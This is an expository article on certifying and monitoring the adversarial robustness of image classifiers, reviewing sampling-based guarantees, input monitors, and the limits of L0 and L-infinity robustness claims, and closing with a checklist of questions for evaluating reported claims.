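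The method draws a large random sample and records each input's confidence and estimated radius. For any choice of ρ and κ, it looks for a sampled input with a confidence of at least κ and a radius below ρ. If there is none, the claim holds at a statistical confidence level that covers all choices of ρ and κ at the same time. One sample can therefore show, for example, that predictions above 90% confidence tolerate a certain change and those above 99% a larger one. The only restriction is that enough sampled inputs must have a confidence of at least κ.

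The required sample size does not depend on the number of coordinates, classes or parameters, since the statistics involve only two numbers per input, but it is still large. To get η = 1% with 99% confidence, for values of κ that at least 1% of inputs reach, Blohm and colleagues used 989,534 images. If the developer fixed ρ and κ in advance, about 46,000 images without a failure would be enough to limit the probability of a confident failure to the same level, one in 10,000. The additional images are needed so that the developer can choose ρ and κ afterwards.

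Blohm and colleagues used PGD to estimate the radii in this case because almost a million complete proofs would take too long. The guarantee then concerns only how often PGD would find an adversarial example within ρ. When they used lower bounds from a verifier instead, the guarantee applied to the true radius, but they weakened η to 5%, which reduced the number of images needed to 31,635. This took about eight minutes for a small MNIST network and four hours for one with 1.7 million parameters. The longest PGD runs took about five hours, for a CIFAR-10 network with 9.5 million parameters.

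The sample must come from the distribution that the claim is about. Blohm and colleagues did not have a million new photographs, so they added random noise to existing ones. In 211 of 230 trials, the test images were consistent with the guarantee. They suggest that differences between the noisy images and real ones explain many of the other 19 trials.

They also prove a version that allows for such differences. If no event's probability differs by more than Λ between the two distributions, the limit of 1% becomes

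$$\frac{0.0001+\Lambda}{0.01-\Lambda}$$

With Λ = 0.001, this is 12%, and with Λ = 0.005 it exceeds 100%, so a difference of half a percentage point is enough to make the guarantee useless. It would be very hard to show that a collection of photographs matches future inputs that closely.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also works from samples, but it estimates the probability that a random change causes a failure for each sample. It predicts this probability from the margins after random changes, and combines the predictions into a curve called the cumulative robustness function. The curve therefore describes robustness to random changes, not to attacks.

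### Monitoring the inputs that arrive

A monitor avoids the question of future inputs by checking those that the classifier actually receives. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, define robustness for a sequence of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. When the outputs are labels, the condition is

$$\text{distance}(x_i,x_j)\le d \;\Rightarrow\; N(x_i)=N(x_j) \quad \text{for all } i,j$$

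The classifier can use any number of labels, provided that any two inputs in the sequence within distance d of each other have the same label. The monitor stores every past input and its label. When a new input arrives, it searches for earlier inputs within distance d and raises an alarm if any of them has a different label.

An alarm proves that the classifier is not d-robust at either of the two inputs, because each is an adversarial example for the other. The absence of an alarm does not establish d-robustness even at the inputs received, since the monitor compares them only with one another and not with the rest of their neighbourhoods. A stream of unrelated photographs may contain no two images within 8/255 of each other, leaving the monitor with nothing to compare. Consecutive video frames would give it more pairs.

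The time and memory the monitor requires do not depend on the size of the network, because it uses only inputs and labels. They do grow with the number of stored inputs and the number of coordinates in each. Gupta and colleagues monitored networks with over 350 million parameters and images with 150,528 coordinates, and reported times from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision. For the largest images, they needed a computer with 256 GB of memory.

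They tested the monitor on streams that contained both original and deliberately altered images. For CIFAR-10 with d = 8/255, they report violation rates of 0.948 for an ordinary network and 0.196 for the 366-million-parameter network of Bartoldson and co-authors. The column heading gives the unit as per cent, but the values only make sense as fractions, equivalent to 94.8% and 19.6%. The 19.6% rate is close to the 20-point drop in that network's accuracy, from about 94% on unaltered images to 74% under AutoAttack.

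The experiment is easier for the monitor than many real attacks would be. If an attacker submits only the altered version of a photograph, the monitor never receives the original and has no pair to detect. The monitor has a better chance against an attacker who submits many slightly different versions of one image to find out which ones change the label.

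## What a proof of d-robustness does not show

A correct proof that a network is d-robust at x shows only that the network gives the same label to every input within distance d of x. That label may still be wrong for x or for some of its neighbours, and the changes that matter in practice may lie outside this neighbourhood.

### Stable labels that are wrong

A network can be d-robust at an input it labels wrongly. The VNN-COMP networks trained for d = 8/255 mislabel about 43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. If a verifier proves d-robustness at one of these images, no change of up to eight grey levels per channel will correct the label.

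Robust accuracy excludes such cases, but an attacker can still use them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the network mislabels the image. Many defences against small changes raise the ordinary error rate, which makes this attack more likely to succeed. Gilmer and colleagues therefore assume that any defence with this side effect makes a system less secure.

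Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees in a section of his own. He argues that the right trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. Suppose an ordinary network labels 95% of unaltered images and 5% of attacked images correctly, while a defended one manages 85% and 50%. If a share p of the inputs comes from an attacker, the two are equally accurate when

$$0.95(1-p) + 0.05p = 0.85(1-p) + 0.50p$$

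which gives p ≈ 18%. The defended network is better only above that share. In a real comparison that the paper reproduces, one defended network beat the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice.

### When the true class changes within distance d

Even if N(x) is the correct label for x, it may be wrong for another input within distance d of x. Consider a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. It is d-robust under L-infinity at any image made only of pure black and pure white pixels, for every d below 0.5, because changing pixels by less than 0.5 does not affect the rounded image. Suppose we add the missing strokes of a 4 to such an image of a 1, in grey at 0.45. A person can read the result as a 4, but the network still labels it 1, as its robustness requires.

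Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, used a classifier of this kind as an example and looked for similar failures in published robust networks. They took an MNIST test image and searched for the closest match among training images of other digits, slightly rotated, shifted or resized. For L0, they copied from the match only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary to make the new digit. For L-infinity, they moved every pixel's value towards the match's by up to 0.3. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones.

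In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to a bound of 0.4 and added images that one of them had altered by hand.

| How the images were made | Distance from the original | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | L0, median 25 pixels | 55% |
| Automatically | L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% |
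| By hand | L-infinity, 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatically | L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | L-infinity, 0.4 | 88% |

The 55% is doubtful. Both papers define an image as changed if at least 70% of the people agree on a new digit. For L0, the text of the 2019 paper gives 48 changed images, 34 that kept the old digit and 18 without agreement, a total of 100. The 2020 paper repeats the 34 and the 18 but replaces the 48 with 55, for a total of 107. The higher figure may come from a looser rule that accepts the most common answer. For L-infinity at 0.3, the 2019 text similarly gives 14 images where its table gives 21%.

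Fourteen images are enough to show that d = 0.3 is not always safe for MNIST. The original strokes stay clearly visible at that distance, but an attacker can add a grey stroke to the black background.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network by Zhang and co-authors with a proved robust accuracy of 87% at d = 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at that distance, the network's labels matched the original digits 96% of the time but matched what people saw 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, they matched what people saw 12% of the time. The proof is still valid, but 87% is not the network's accuracy on images within 0.4 of the test set.

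Both papers also claim that training for robustness makes this problem worse. On the images at 0.4 that people read as a new digit, an undefended network agreed with them 51% of the time, and the robust networks between 8% and 27%. This comparison uses about 37 images. It also depends on which undefended network is used. Under L0, the undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time in the 2019 paper, slightly less than two of the robust networks (56% and 58%), and 80% of the time in the 2020 paper. The robust networks' figures are the same in both papers. Better evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with increasing bounds, where larger bounds led to less agreement with people.

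No single d can include a harmless change to x and exclude a smaller change that turns x into a different digit. Suppose the nearest image that people read as a different digit is at distance 0.35 from x, and a harmless change, such as a lighter background, is at distance 0.5. A network that labels x correctly and is 0.5-robust there must mislabel the first image. Reducing d to 0.3 avoids requiring that error, but the claim then does not cover the lighter background.

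For photographs, the usual bounds are smaller than the known class changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and an ImageNet example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. The usual bounds, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, are about a third and a quarter of these. However, smaller changes might also alter the class, so these examples do not prove that the usual bounds are safe. Under L0, the six pixels that FocusBranch could handle are well below the median of 25, though changing the class of an ambiguous digit may take far fewer.

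### Counterexamples that people would also relabel

A verifier may refute d-robustness with an ambiguous image whose new label is reasonable. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, call this a false positive. In one of their examples, a 0 already looks a little like a 6, and the network labels a slightly altered copy as a 6.

To find out how common this is, they ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with about 1,000 images for each network and value of d. They used nine other classifiers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10 in place of human judges. They counted a label as reasonable for an image if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, assigned it. A counterexample was a false positive if the network's label for it was reasonable.

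The paper's main figures are 6.9% for MNIST (48 of 695 counterexamples) and 1.95% for CIFAR-10 (12 of 615), each from a single network at d = 0.03. Across all the networks and distances, the rates ranged from 2.8% to 8.8% for MNIST and from 1.95% to 4.9% for CIFAR-10.

Afzal and colleagues then checked the counterexamples for those two networks by eye. For MNIST, they rejected 13 of the 48 false positives but found 44 others that the classifiers had missed. The corrected count is 79 of 695, or 11.4%, although the paper prints 12.86%. For CIFAR-10, it is 35 of 615, or 5.7%. The classifiers missed more than half of the false positives in both cases, which makes them a poor substitute for human judges.

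A change of 0.03 is less than eight grey levels, which is far too small to draw a new digit, so most of these images were probably ambiguous before the verifier changed them.

Afzal and colleagues argue that the standard property is too strict and stops verifiers from approving trustworthy networks. They propose allowing the network to use any label that is reasonable for x throughout the neighbourhood. When they repeated the MNIST check with this weaker requirement, false positives fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples, or 3.2%. The effect on approvals seems small for this network, because the number of proved claims rose only from 294 to 307, out of 993. More than half of the 79 images with a false positive also had a genuine counterexample within the same distance. Counterexamples are therefore worth inspecting before calling them faults, but a reasonable label at one counterexample does not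 show that the rest of the neighbourhood is safe.

### Changes outside the neighbourhood

Many ordinary changes to an image are large under both L0 and L-infinity. The table shows four changes to a 784-pixel greyscale image and whether two typical claims cover them.

| Change | L-infinity distance | L0 distance | Covered by L-infinity, d = 0.3 | Covered by L0, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
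| Every pixel becomes 0.1 lighter | 0.1 | 784 | yes | no |
| A white stroke 20 pixels tall moves sideways by one pixel | 1 | 40 | no | no |
| A white 5-by-5 sticker appears on a black background | 1 | 25 | no | no |

A person would hardly notice the moved stroke. In the table, 20 pixels on one side of it turn from white to black, and 20 on the other from black to white.

Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known MNIST network by Madry and co-authors, which had withstood many attacks limited to changes of at most 0.3 in L-infinity distance. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from any bright part of the digit, and the network failed on every image. A second attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle and typically needed six attempts to cause an error. Neither result contradicts the network's robustness at 0.3, because both attacks made much larger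 changes.

A developer who expects such changes can state a separate claim about them. The formula still says "for all", but x' ranges over a different set, such as every rotation of x by up to ten degrees. VHAGaR already handles rotation and brightness this way for small networks, and *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) mentions training methods that make such geometric claims provable. It also cites a finding that training on adversarial examples can make a network less reliable on some naturally different images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training directly against natural variation, such as lighting and weather.

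Dreossi and colleagues describe another approach, which searches over descriptions of a scene, such as the positions of its objects, and uses a renderer to turn each description into a picture. A picture counts as adversarial only if it makes the whole system, such as a vehicle, violate its safety requirements. A wrong label does not count if the vehicle's other controls can handle it.

### Robustness under several distances

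Training for one distance may give little protection under another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured this with L-infinity and the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples within 4/255 under L-infinity. It labelled 71.0% of the test images correctly under L-infinity attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could use either distance, and 8.7% when the attacker could use either L-infinity changes or small rotations and shifts.

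The effect was asymmetrical. A network trained only for L1 still labelled 53.1% of inputs correctly when the attacker could use either distance. Training for both distances raised this to 61.1%. Without any trade-off, one network could have reached at most 66.2%, the lower of the two specialised networks' scores when each faced the attacks it was trained to resist.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that for some data the conflict is unavoidable. Suppose the class is +1 or −1, one strong coordinate usually equals the class, and each of 10,000 weak coordinates averages 0.02 times the class, with a lot of random noise. One attacker shifts every weak coordinate by 0.04 towards the other class, a tiny change under L-infinity. Another attacker reverses the strong coordinate and changes nothing else. An input of class +1 from the first attacker then has exactly the same distribution as an input of class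 −1 from the second. No classifier can tell them apart, so every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%.

The second attack has size 2 under L1 but changes only one coordinate, so the same argument shows that L-infinity and L0 can conflict even when d = 1 under L0. Real images need not have this structure, and the drop from 66.2% to 61.1% suggests a much milder conflict for CIFAR-10.

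Separate claims about each kind of change also do not cover an attacker who combines them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network to resist both L-infinity changes and rotations. It labelled 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one kind of change, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix weaker versions of both.

Recent papers often report "union accuracy", the share of images that a network labels correctly under every attack in a set. It can't exceed the lowest of the separate scores, and with scores of 60% and 50% under two distances, it could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. *S2O* (2026) adds a term based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing training method. It claims the best union accuracy so far for CIFAR-10 under L1, Euclidean and L-infinity attacks, for two sets of bounds, one with 2/255 under L-infinity and the other with 8/255. These figures come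 from attacks, so they don't prove that the network is robust.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) warns that training for provable robustness in L-infinity may not be enough for the Euclidean distance, even though the neighbourhoods overlap. For a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean neighbourhood of radius 0.5 allows a single coordinate to change by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity limit of 8/255. The corners of the L-infinity cube lie at a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, so neither neighbourhood contains the other. In the paper's experiments, training for several distances together gave better proved results than training for one, at every size of change tested. For classifiers that vote over noisy copies of an input, the choice of distance also affects which noise works best. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*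 (2025) obtained its best certificates with Laplace noise for L1 and Gaussian noise for L-infinity.

### Attackers who choose their own inputs

The definition fixes x and lets the attacker change it slightly. Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom work under this rule. They distinguish five degrees of freedom and looked for a realistic case of each:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
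|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | no convincing example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | an illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks genuine | a disguise worn past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Any input with the required content | spam or malware |
| Any input at all | a face image that unlocks a stolen phone |

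Viewers of the illegal stream will accept cropping or a thick border, so the attacker can make large changes. A spammer writes the message from scratch and has no original to stay close to. Even for the traffic-sign attacks that researchers often mention, Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier than calculating a subtle change and always works.

A proof of d-robustness at one image x does not protect a classifier from an attacker who can choose a different image, even if the attacker can then make only small changes to it. If the classifier's robust accuracy is 62%, an attacker who picks five test images at random has a 91% chance that at least one is already misclassified or has an adversarial example within d.

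This is a strong objection to using d-robustness as a general measure of security, but it is weaker where the attacker's limits resemble a bound on distance. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam detection that limited the attacker's changes by L0 distance and gave a realistic reason for the limit. They also accept that research on small changes can serve purposes other than security, such as understanding how networks generalise.

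### Distance as a person would judge it

Several of these problems would disappear if the distance matched human judgement. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, propose a definition of this kind. They assume an "oracle", such as a human judge, that always gives the true label. The oracle first extracts the features that matter for the task, written g(x), and then chooses a label c(x) from them. An input x' is adversarial if

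$$N(x') \ne N(x), \qquad c(x') = c(x), \qquad \text{distance}\big(g(x), g(x')\big) < \delta$$

The distance compares only the features. If people ignore the background when they read a digit, a background change has distance zero, however many pixels it alters. The attack on Madry's network would then fall within any bound. A change of true class could not count as harmless, because x and x' must have the same true label. Wang and colleagues also prove that a network can lose robustness in this sense by relying on just one feature that the oracle ignores.

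Finding g is difficult. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a developer who could model the oracle would not need to train a classifier. They reply that some security tasks have a usable oracle. For example, opening a PDF file in a virtual machine can show whether it does anything malicious, but this is slow, so a learned classifier is still useful. For images, they point to research on the human visual system, but that research does not supply a formula that a verifier could use.

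Tramèr and colleagues prove a formal version of the objection. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Anyone with such a distance could take one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example. This classifier would make no mistakes, so finding the distance is at least as hard as classifying every input correctly.

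The theorem concerns perfect alignment, and a distance that is only approximately aligned might still be useful. But if another neural network calculates the distance, that network may have its own adversarial examples, and a verifier would have to analyse both networks together. Human judgement also varies. Gilmer and colleagues note that whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

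### The case for the exact definition

L0 and L-infinity are crude measures of similarity, but anyone can calculate them exactly. Two teams that disagree about a claim can settle it by running the same network on the same input. One adversarial example refutes the claim, however it was found. Gilmer and colleagues report that three follow-up studies together showed 18 published defences to be weaker than their developers had claimed. They see this as a sign that robustness is hard to measure. It also shows that outsiders could test the claims, which would have been harder if each team had used its own idea of visual similarity.

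The exact definition also makes automatic testing possible. If d is too small for the true class to change, an image's label is correct for every input within distance d of it. Goodfellow and co-authors originally intended small-norm changes as a simple test problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions optimised the test measure directly and did not seem to carry over. Jacobsen and colleagues, though critics, still consider the test a useful benchmark.

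When every neighbour has the same true class as x, a network must be d-robust at x to label them all correctly. If it is not d-robust there, then it makes a mistake close to x. A proof of d-robustness rules out only mistakes of that kind. The definition is therefore worth keeping, with other tests added for the changes to the input that it leaves out.

### Questions to ask about a reported claim

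1. Which network, inputs, distance and d does the claim refer to, and does L0 count pixels or coordinates?
2. Does it rest on a proof or on failed attacks, and how many inputs remain unsettled?
3. Is the network's label correct at each input counted as robust?
4. Could the true class change within d, and has anyone asked people to check?
5. If a counterexample refutes the claim, would a person call its new label a mistake?
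6. Which likely changes, such as rotation, lighting or stickers, lie outside the neighbourhood?
7. How does the same network perform under other distances and under combined changes?
8. Can an attacker choose the starting input, or submit many inputs until one works?
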